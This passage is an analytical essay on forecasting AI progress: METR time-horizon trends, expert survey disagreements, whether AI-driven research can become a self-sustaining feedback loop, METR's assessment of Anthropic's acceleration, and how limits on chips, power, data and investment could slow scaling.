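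Models did worse on work that can't be marked automatically. METR asked them to design new evaluations that its researchers might use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. The models are improving, though. METR rated the best designs of a year ago "clearly below the bar" and those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

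One would expect a gap between software and other fields, because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the output. It may take a year to find out whether a choice of research direction was right, and experts may still disagree then. But fields with shorter horizons don't necessarily improve more slowly. In earlier work across other fields, METR found similar exponential growth from very different starting points. If the horizon in some field is a hundredth of the one for software and grows just as fast, that field is two years behind when horizons grow tenfold a year, and about four years behind when they grow 3.3 times a year.

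If horizons in the harder field grow more slowly, the gap widens and no fixed delay will describe it. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this is happening, by comparing benchmark trends with records of work inside OpenAI and Google. METR's own tests offer little help in deciding between a fixed delay and a widening gap. They include some code and some mathematics partly because these are easy to grade, which is also why developers train on them.

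Forecasters can't yet calculate a growth rate from METR's results on judgment either. The set contains few tasks that test it, and ratings such as "clearly below" and "borderline above" rank the designs without measuring how far apart they are. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. A forecaster can estimate, within a wide range, how much the length of software tasks that models can complete will grow by next year, but METR's judgment ratings support at most the forecast that next year's models will probably do better than this year's.

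## Why experts disagree about the next few years

Forecasts more than a year ahead usually rely on experts, whose answers differ by decades. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a superhuman AI researcher arrives in September 2027.

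Other recent forecasts fall between these dates. In November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel gave his own view two weeks earlier in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). The table also includes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's estimate, which comes from Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026).

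| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert on the panel | AI outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Median superforecaster on the panel | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Patel | AI at least matches the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
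| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year, if nobody slows down |

The panel's date of 2050 assumes that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such AI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the median expert put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier, 50% on 2050 or earlier and 75% on 2065 or earlier. Multiplying by the 80% gives an overall chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% only around 2057.

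Some of the gap arises because the forecasts are about different events. AI research is one occupation, while the panel's milestone requires success in all of them, so a single profession that is hard to automate could delay it for years. Someone could, without contradiction, expect superhuman AI researchers in 2028 and the panel's milestone in 2045. But that person would have to believe that superhuman AI researchers can't quickly work out how to automate everything else, and Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about whether they can.

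Individual experts are also very unsure, and their own uncertainty accounts for about half the variance in the panel's forecasts. If discussion removed all the differences between experts but left each of them as unsure as before, the variance would halve, and the spread, measured by the standard deviation, would shrink by only about 29%.

Experts can also disagree when their forecasts are similar. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the panellists gave broadly similar forecasts for data centres and company valuations, but for opposite reasons. Some thought they were forecasting a bubble, while others thought AI agents would let companies raise revenue enormously without hiring. The two groups would react very differently to a bad quarter for AI companies.

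### How much weight a recent trend deserves

The panel seems to give recent trends very little weight. Its median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success, and the median superforecaster expected this in 2028. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Reaching eight hours would take about 2.4 doublings, or 17 months at the older pace of one doubling every seven months, which gives September 2027. Starting from the 3.1 hours that METR published in May, the same pace gives February 2027, and a doubling every 3.6 months gives October 2026. The experts' forecast therefore implies that progress will slow to well below even its older pace.

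In late 2025, the panel also forecast scores on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That result probably represents less than the five years of progress the forecast implies, because the model solved five problems in a set of only 15.

There are reasonable arguments for caution about fast trends. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) discusses people who predict the largest and fastest transformation in human history within a few years. He starts from the view that such a prediction is unlikely before considering the specific evidence, because crazy things rarely happen. He accepts that AI is improving rapidly and that these people have a better forecasting record than many of their critics.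 He doubts the speed and scale of the change they predict, but admits that none of his arguments is decisive.

This caution applies much more to some forecasts than to others. History is a good reason to doubt that the economy will change beyond recognition by 2030, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a software trend that has held for several years will hold for one more. The panel's forecast for eight-hour tasks was about that kind of trend.

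A more specific reason for caution is that the causes of a fast trend may run out. *METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, calculates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of spending on computing power and can no longer expand so cheaply. METR's estimate in November was still about tenfold a year, so the slowdown hasn't come yet. The mechanism is sound, but nobody has shown that they can predict when it will take effect.

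A combined total can also accelerate when none of its parts does. Todd finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Throughout, OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold, then 4.9-fold, then 6.4-fold, although neither company has accelerated. As the second company makes up more of the total, combined growth approaches tenfold, but only if that company can keep growing as fast when it is much larger.

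### Whether the tests measure what matters

Ramez Naam, a futurist who expects very fast but not runaway progress, thinks real research is much harder than benchmarks suggest. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he argues that measured progress on real work looks nothing like METR's time horizons or *AI 2027*. Many people who use AI at work have a similar impression. One reader told Patel that he used these systems all day in a real job and that Patel's claims were "not what I am seeing at all".

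Patel concedes most of this in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He thinks AI systems are still worse than people at almost everything, and notes that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. But he argues that an AI that excelled at machine-learning research, even if it excelled at nothing else, could produce successors that are good at everything, including video editing. On this view, AI's skill at machine-learning research is a better guide to its future than its usefulness in an ordinary office.

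The argument then depends on whether AI research is easy to check, as mathematics is. Patel thinks it is, because a developer can measure pretraining loss on text the model hasn't seen, time how long a model takes to master a new video game, or count the open mathematics problems it solves. Cindy Wu, one of his critics, replied that someone first has to define measures that a model can't game, and that turning a vague goal into such a measure is most of the work.

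Wu has a good point. Kaplan's figures show that models with nearly the same pretraining loss can differ widely in capability, so even the best of these measures misses a large part of progress. METR's researchers also found in November that AI-designed evaluations weren't useful to them, and designing evaluations is close to the task Wu describes. Still, improving something with an imperfect measure can bring large gains, and developers have improved their models for years by lowering pretraining loss.

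Mathematicians have had a parallel argument. Toby Ord points out that AI can prove things but has shown very little sign of asking powerful questions or founding new fields. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium problem without being able to do either. He adds that mathematicians want understanding, so they value a new idea such as group theory more than a long list of proved conjectures. An AI company mostly wants to know which training recipe works, so working through thousands of small conjectures would be more valuable in AI research than in mathematics.

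### Whether an essential ability is missing

Current models still need far more data than people do to learn something new, and they don't learn much on the job. Patel had argued for a year and a half that this limits how useful they are at work, and he still thinks so. If AI research also requires the ability to learn as people do, companies can't automate that research until human researchers give models this ability, which could take one year or 20.

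Kokotajlo expects the reverse order. AI systems would automate research while they still had their present weaknesses, and inefficient learning would then "melt away relatively quickly" as progress accelerated. Patel supports a similar view by pointing to the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Before its publication in 2017, many researchers had seen the value of its central component, attention, which lets a network relate distant pieces of text. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If major advances are combinations of known ideas, a persistent system that has read everything may find them without any new ability.

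The example relies on hindsight. In 2015, many combinations of known ideas seemed plausible, and most would have failed. Choosing among them took either good judgment or a lot of experiments, and AI systems have so far shown more persistence than judgment. But data may be less of an obstacle than people often assume. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the better data came from improved methods of filtering text and generating synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers can do that work without expertise in other fields, so AI could plausibly take it over.

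Erdil also thinks today's weaknesses are temporary. He expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online game store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027. Yet his median date for full automation is 2040, mainly because he doubts that the research feedback loop will be strong enough to close the remaining gaps quickly.

### When the research feedback loop would accelerate

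Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a possibility that Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about. Future AI systems might handle the whole development cycle, from choosing research questions to testing new models, and the research feedback loop could then keep accelerating progress even without more chips.

Whether this would happen depends on a race between better researchers and harder problems. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and R all the research effort to date, and suppose that each doubling of R yields r doublings of A. Then A is proportional to R^r. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, twice the efficiency allows twice as much research a month, so the rate at which R grows is proportional to A:

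dR/dt = k × R^r

Here k is a constant that sets the starting speed. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. The table shows how long each later doubling would take.

| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort (r) | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
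| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months |

The parameter r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates only if r is greater than 1. If r is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes four times as much work as the last, but the work goes only twice as fast, so the doubling takes twice as long. If r is 2, each doubling takes only 1.4 times as much work as the last, so it takes less time.

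In the bottom row, an infinite number of doublings would fit into less than 21 months. That can't happen, and Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) identifies one of the reasons. Each trip around the loop takes time because developers have to train the new model before it can help with research. Growth can become infinitely fast on paper only if this generation time quickly approaches zero. If the largest training runs take three or four months, the third doubling in the table would finish before a new model of that kind was ready. Developers could still gain several doublings from one generation or improve models without retraining them from scratch. Growth could then be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinitely fast.

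### Why experiments may hold the loop back

The formula above assumes that twice as much AI labour produces twice as much research. Researchers also have to test their ideas, and experiments need computing power. Economists often represent this with a Cobb-Douglas function, in which output is the product of the inputs, each raised to a fixed power. If labour and experiments matter equally:

research speed = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

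If the stock of chips stays fixed, researchers who work 100 times as fast speed up research only tenfold. Research speed then grows with the square root of efficiency, so progress accelerates only if each doubling of cumulative effort yields more than two doublings of efficiency, instead of more than one.

But better algorithms can also reduce the computing power that experiments need. If a company needs half the computing power to train a model of a given quality, it can run twice as many tests on models of that quality. The number of experiments then grows along with labour, and the threshold goes back to one. This only helps when small tests are informative. Davidson has pointed out that some improvements barely show up in small models, and testing those would still need large runs. The threshold is probably between one and two, and nobody has measured r precisely either.

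Cotra uses similar reasoning in reverse to estimate how much AI must be speeding up researchers if a company's overall rate of progress has doubled. Progress comes from training computing power and algorithms. If each normally contributes half, and training computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply the whole increase. Their contribution must rise from 0.5 to 1.5, which means algorithms must improve three times as fast. If algorithms normally contribute two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty.

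To double or triple the speed of research, researchers would need to work four to nine times as fast, because research speed depends on the square root of labour. Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that the speed-up needed by now is perhaps tenfold. This would be as if each researcher had ten working days for every calendar day, which is different from giving each researcher nine assistants.

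Other evidence on researchers' speed is weaker. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the years before AI wrote much of it, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that the increase still means researchers' total output has more than doubled, if each line of code is as good and as concise as before. That's a big assumption, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

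### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best public evidence on the loop comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined the company's internal data. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed benchmark results, training computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither requested nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

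METR found that progress on well-specified tasks was twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. But METR wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or three times the old rate, and the team wasn't unanimous. Scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI gave a central estimate of a 1.9-fold speedup, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions, such as a different distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gave an estimate of 1.4.

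The unreleased models matter a lot here, because the public models alone could support the view that Anthropic made a single jump with its first Mythos model and then progressed at roughly its earlier pace. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested after that release that the jump might be a temporary effect of the model's size, and that Anthropic's internal benchmarks might exaggerate it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the newer internal models rule out a single jump. They certainly make it less likely, but Anthropic's progress was relatively slow before late 2025, which would make any later speed-up look larger.

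The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than the speed. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computing power as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. Taken literally, that guess means that Anthropic's pace without AI's help would have been 1.2 if the overall pace is 2, or 1.08 if it is 1.4. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas, but another named hiring as probably the biggest factor.

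In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average, close to Cotra's estimate of ten. But people voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Developers who feel much faster may be using the time they save on less valuable work.

Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's report, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. Forecasters must therefore rely on METR's judgment for the most important part of the case.

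There is some reason to trust that judgment, because METR had expected much less acceleration, so it wasn't confirming its own prediction, and it criticised Anthropic despite depending on the company for access. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI wasn't yet doubling the speed of its research. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the leading indicators in the private version. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's view that the public version understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

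The result comes from a single company and from tasks with clear answers. METR also reported that AI couldn't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". So the doubled pace mostly reflects AI helping people do research, while the formula for a runaway loop describes AI doing research by itself.

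### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Naam calculates that the feedback loop would need to be five to ten times stronger even to sustain itself. He thinks better AI may be needed just to maintain the present pace of progress, because ideas get harder to find and each step takes exponentially more resources. He also argued that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. He wrote this in late September, six weeks before METR published its assessment.

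METR's finding weakens that last point but doesn't refute the calculation. A loop can double the pace of progress and still be too weak to sustain that pace. In the table's r = 0.5 row, progress slows down even though AI does all the research. The test of whether the loop sustains itself is whether the pace holds or keeps rising without faster growth in staff or chips. METR has measured about a year of faster progress, and AI probably became the main cause only towards the end of that year.

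Cotra accepts that ideas get harder to find but draws a different conclusion. Anthropic's human workforce can't grow much faster than before, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold progress at twice the old pace. But AI's contribution has been growing very fast, and if the acceleration compounds, an extrapolation that Cotra calls naive gives superintelligence within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This supports Cotra's view, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and a bottleneck can be hard to see until a company reaches it.

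Erdil gives a 10% to 20% chance that, within the next three years, a feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research will produce many years of progress in a few months. Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil accepts that AI can speed up research, but he doubts that the loop would continue through many orders of magnitude of improvement, because the evidence so far covers only its beginning.

These two estimates are closer than they sound. A probability of 20% means odds of one to four, and 50% means even odds. To move from the first to the second, someone would only need evidence that is four times as likely if the loop will run away as if it won't. Someone starting from 10% would need evidence nine times as likely. One more year of data could easily be that informative, but moving someone from 1% to even odds would take far stronger evidence.

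Specialists have also often underestimated the speed-up. In spring 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged it very unlikely that AI was making Anthropic's staff work as if they were four times as fast. By the formula above, a fourfold speed-up would double the pace of algorithmic progress. If algorithms normally contribute half of overall progress, that would make overall progress 1.5 times as fast. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected an overall speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

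### Two forecasters who changed their minds

Kokotajlo moved his forecast later after publishing *AI 2027*, and by late 2025 he was giving a date around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. Progress had been slower than in the scenario, where a superhuman AI researcher arrives 29 months after publication. Lifland and Kokotajlo first estimated that progress in 2025 was at 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the researcher would arrive after about 45 months, around the end of 2028. At their later estimate of 75%, it would arrive in the middle of 2028.

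By November 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his forecast earlier again, and thought it slightly more likely than not that companies would fully automate AI research in 2027. The revised grade can explain only part of this change. He told Patel he had changed his forecast because companies already seemed close to full automation. Mowshowitz notes that the pace of progress doubled several months earlier than in the scenario. *AI 2027* therefore overestimated benchmark progress in 2025 and underestimated how much AI would speed up research in 2026. Someone who believes in a strong feedback loop would naturally give the second error more weight.

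Patel's change was larger and quicker. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Within three months he expected it by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Progress in mathematics impressed him most. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later they solved a Millennium problem. He had once asked why models with such broad knowledge never connected ideas from different fields to discover something new, and they now do this in mathematics.

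METR's assessment and figures from the companies also influenced him. Among OpenAI's researchers, the tenth who used internal coding agents most went from about $1,000 of use a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. The spending figure measures what goes into research, not the results, and Naam warns that impressive numbers of this kind can hide sharply diminishing returns. The 26% depends on what Anthropic counts as leading. Mathematical results are better evidence of ability because outsiders can check the proofs, but they are weaker evidence about AI research.

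Most panellists have changed their views much less than Patel. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them twice, nine months apart, to rate how important a technology AI would be by 2040. On its ten-level scale, level 8 means the technology of a century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. They gave their second answers in April and May, before the summer's results in mathematics and METR's assessment, so it's unclear how much their views have changed since.

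In their pilot study with eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute also looked for evidence that would bring the two groups' forecasts closer. The forecasts nearly matched when participants supposed that AI could do month-long research projects. The experts then put the chance of a threefold acceleration by 2029 at 20.5%, and the superforecasters put it at 18%. Supposing that AI could do day-long tasks made little difference, because many participants already expected it.

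The experts and superforecasters still disagreed about AI's effects. When participants gave probabilities for extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the experts' median was above 18% for every event and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when asked to suppose a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. The superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent such events however fast AI improved. The sample was tiny, and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude, but the results suggest that people could agree on the pace of AI research and still disagree about what AI will do to society.

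## What a slowdown in scaling would change

Most of these forecasts would move later if scaling slowed, but "slowdown" can mean three different things. Resources may grow more slowly because chip factories, power grids or lenders can't keep up. Resources may instead grow as fast as before while each addition improves models less. Or developers and governments may deliberately hold training back.

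Forecasters would notice different causes of a slowdown at different times. Weak chip orders show up in sales figures well before they affect any model. Smaller gains from scaling become visible only after developers have trained and tested the next models, and even then people can mistake one disappointing release for a trend. A deliberate limit on scaling might not show up in chip sales.

### The reception of GPT-5

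OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, almost two and a half years after GPT-4. Many people had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but GPT-5 seemed only somewhat better than o3, which was four months old. Gary Marcus called it overhyped. The computer scientist Cal Newport asked in The New Yorker, *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* (2025).

A forecaster who took this as a return to METR's older trend would have moved some dates much later. GPT-5's time horizon was two hours and 17 minutes, so tasks that take a person a working month (about 167 hours) were 6.2 doublings away. If each doubling took four months, AI would reach them around September 2027. At the older pace of seven months, it would take until early 2029. Kokotajlo had moved his forecast to around 2030 by the end of 2025, although GPT-5 was at most one of the reasons.

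Progress didn't slow down. GPT-5's time horizon on METR's revised tasks was about 3.5 hours, and 13 months later GPT-6 Astra's was about a working week. Doubling every seven months would have given 13 hours by then, and doubling every four months would have given 34. The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't show a slowdown either. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), 24 points above GPT-5. The best scores rose by about 18 points a year between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and by about 19 a year after that.

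People had compared GPT-5 with GPT-4 and overlooked the reasoning models in between. The release was also weak evidence for critics' view that scaling was producing smaller gains, because by Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI had used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5.

### Chips and electricity

The supply of AI chips is still growing fast, though more slowly than in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI finds the change statistically insignificant and suspects a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia hadn't recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

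The leading developers have grown faster than the chip supply. Anthropic's spending on computing power is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. They can grow this fast because other companies still use most of the world's AI chips. But Epoch AI points out that the top developers may hold a much larger share within a few years, and after that they can grow only about as fast as total chip production.

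Suppose a company uses 15% of the world's AI computing power and quadruples its use every year, while the total grows 2.6-fold. Its share rises to 23% after one year, 36% after two, 55% after three and 84% after four. Well before the fourth year, the company's growth would have to slow towards 2.6-fold a year, even without a shortage, crash or new law. That would be a fall from 2 doublings a year to about 1.4, or 31%.

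Scaling could also slow suddenly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that almost all of this computing power comes from chips made by a single foundry in Taiwan. An earthquake or a blockade could cut the supply of new chips within weeks, and nobody can predict that by extrapolating a trend.

Electricity limits growth mainly because the infrastructure to supply it takes time to build. By January 2026 the world's AI chips had the computing power of about 15 million Nvidia H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). A country can generate that much, but a developer has to get power to a particular site, which takes a grid connection or its own power plant, as well as the neighbours' consent. In November, US voters rejected AI data centres in 40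 of 41 ballot measures.

So far these obstacles haven't stopped the largest sites from growing. Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, faster than chip sales have grown.

### Data

A shortage of data differs from a shortage of chips because a developer can't fully make up for it with a larger model. Under DeepMind's scaling law, Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.94 includes 0.083 from the model's limited size and 0.163 from its limited data. Without more data, even an infinitely large model would lower the loss by only 0.083, to about 1.85. Growing the model and data together, with a hundred times the computing power, would lower it by 0.123.

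That calculation assumes every token is as useful as the last. Developers have got around the limit partly by filtering text better and generating synthetic text. Reinforcement learning depends more on problems with checkable answers than on new text. Data may therefore be a tighter limit in fields like law or medicine, where it's harder to generate good examples and check them automatically.

### Money and the fall in AI shares

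Investment is probably the limit that could tighten fastest. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 estimate that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Companies in that position have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to cover the difference, so investors' opinions start to matter.

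Worldwide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. If computing power per dollar of chips rose 1.4-fold each year, increasing new capacity 2.5-fold a year would require spending to grow about 1.8-fold a year. After two years, spending would exceed $3 trillion a year, about a tenth of the size of the US economy.

AI companies' shares fell sharply in autumn 2026. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% on November 5, to about 12% below its October record (*AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). Reuters described worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction (*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, 2026).

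A lower share price makes it more expensive for companies to raise money for new data centres, but they can keep using the chips they have and will mostly finish the data centres they have already paid for. If spending fell in early 2027, the effect on training would probably be small that year and much larger in 2028. The share falls are therefore a reason to widen forecasts for 2028 and beyond, but only a weak reason to lower a forecast for the end of 2027.

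Customers still want more tokens than the industry can supply. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found in May that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. There is little sign that the chips would sit idle today, though investors can reasonably doubt that such spending will earn a good return.

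### The AI100 panel's case that scaling is near its limits

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), based at Stanford University, asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. In its third report, published on November 10, 2026, the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years but thinks scaling is running into shortages of data and computing power (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). The panel sees the frontier moving towards reasoning and computing power applied when a model is used.

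The panel also considers computing power for frontier models too expensive, and thinks future gains will come more from better algorithms and from smaller models that reason for longer (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*). It concludes that AI "is not yet paying its way", because its effects don't show up in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns.

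Public data on the largest training runs support part of this. Our World in Data reports that training computation for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, and that GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimate, at 9.4 × 10^26 operations. The previous year's record, set by xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, was about 5 × 10^26, according to Epoch AI. The record therefore grew 1.9-fold in 14 months, when the long-run trend would have given 5.5-fold. The true record may be higher, because about half of the notable models have no estimate, and many of those are the newest leading models.

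Models nevertheless kept improving quickly. Fable 5.2 scored 174, higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted, though Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is a single data point. The seven models with the highest estimated computation all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google, but an Anthropic model has the highest capability score. OpenAI's published losses also show that pretraining improved faster in 2026 than in the previous three years.

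Whether the panel is right depends partly on what counts as scaling. There is fair evidence of a slowdown if scaling means ever larger training runs on more human text. But if it also includes reinforcement learning and the computing power used when a model runs, the shift the panel describes is more scaling. Neither definition supports a forecast that capability is about to level off, and the panel doesn't make one. It expects the next five years to be as surprising as the last five if the pace continues.

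### Why slower growth in computing power would also slow algorithms

Better algorithms may not make up for having fewer chips, because researchers need the same chips for the experiments that improve algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modeled this connection and used the model to project METR's time horizon.

Their model has two parts. A model's time horizon depends on its training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency improves at a rate that depends on the computing power available for experiments, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last. After a transition of some months, this gives:

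growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training computation + s × growth of experimental computation)

- Growth means the rate of exponential growth, so a rate half as high means a doubling time twice as long.
- γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective training computation rises by 1%. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at about 0.45.
- s is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when experimental computation rises by 1%. An estimate for OpenAI is about 0.95.

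With these values, doubling the training computation without changing the algorithms makes the horizon 1.37 times as long. If experiments double too, and researchers have time to benefit from them, the horizon becomes 1.85 times as long.

Halving the growth of all computing power halves the growth of the time horizon. If algorithms kept improving at their old rate, the horizon's growth would fall by only about 26%, but slower growth in computing power also limits the experiments that improve algorithms, which nearly doubles the fall. In a version of the model that includes human researchers, whose numbers keep growing 1.6-fold a year, the horizon's growth falls by about 45%.

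To test part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms were nearly the same. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose in a roughly straight line as training computation increased about 10,000-fold. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after correcting for models trained on too little data for their size. Whitfill and colleagues don't treat the result as decisive, because most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks and the line levelled off somewhat at the top.

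They then converted OpenAI's spending projections, which The Information reported in September 2025, into computing power. The projected computing power grows at near its old rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. The table shows the effect on tasks that take a person a month.

| Success rate | Effect of the slowdown |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2033 instead of 2029 |
| 80% | 7 years later |

The delay is longer for the stricter standard because AI reaches it later, so more of the progress has to happen after growth has slowed. Diminishing returns would lengthen the delay further. When Whitfill and colleagues assumed that extra computation helps less and less, in line with the levelling off in their data, the delay in reaching week-long tasks at 50% success grew from two years to seven.

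A year later, the dates forecast without a slowdown already look much too late. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that time horizons would keep doubling every seven months, but the doubling time has recently been about 3.6 months, and leading models already do week-long tasks. Under their forecasting model, a doubling time half as long should mean that computing power is growing about tenfold a year. But spending at Anthropic and OpenAI is growing only three- or fourfold a year, and chips aren't improving nearly fast enough to make up the difference.

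Something other than computing power has therefore sped up progress, such as reinforcement learning or AI's help with research. The main version of the model excludes AI's help with research by assuming that experiments are the only input to better algorithms. In the version that includes researchers, if AI made the effective research workforce grow tenfold a year rather than 1.6-fold, and computing power had been growing fourfold, halving the growth of computing power would slow the horizon's growth by only about 28%. The link between computing power and better algorithms is well founded, but the estimate of a seven-year delay depends on a pace of progress that no longer holds.

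### How long a delay would be

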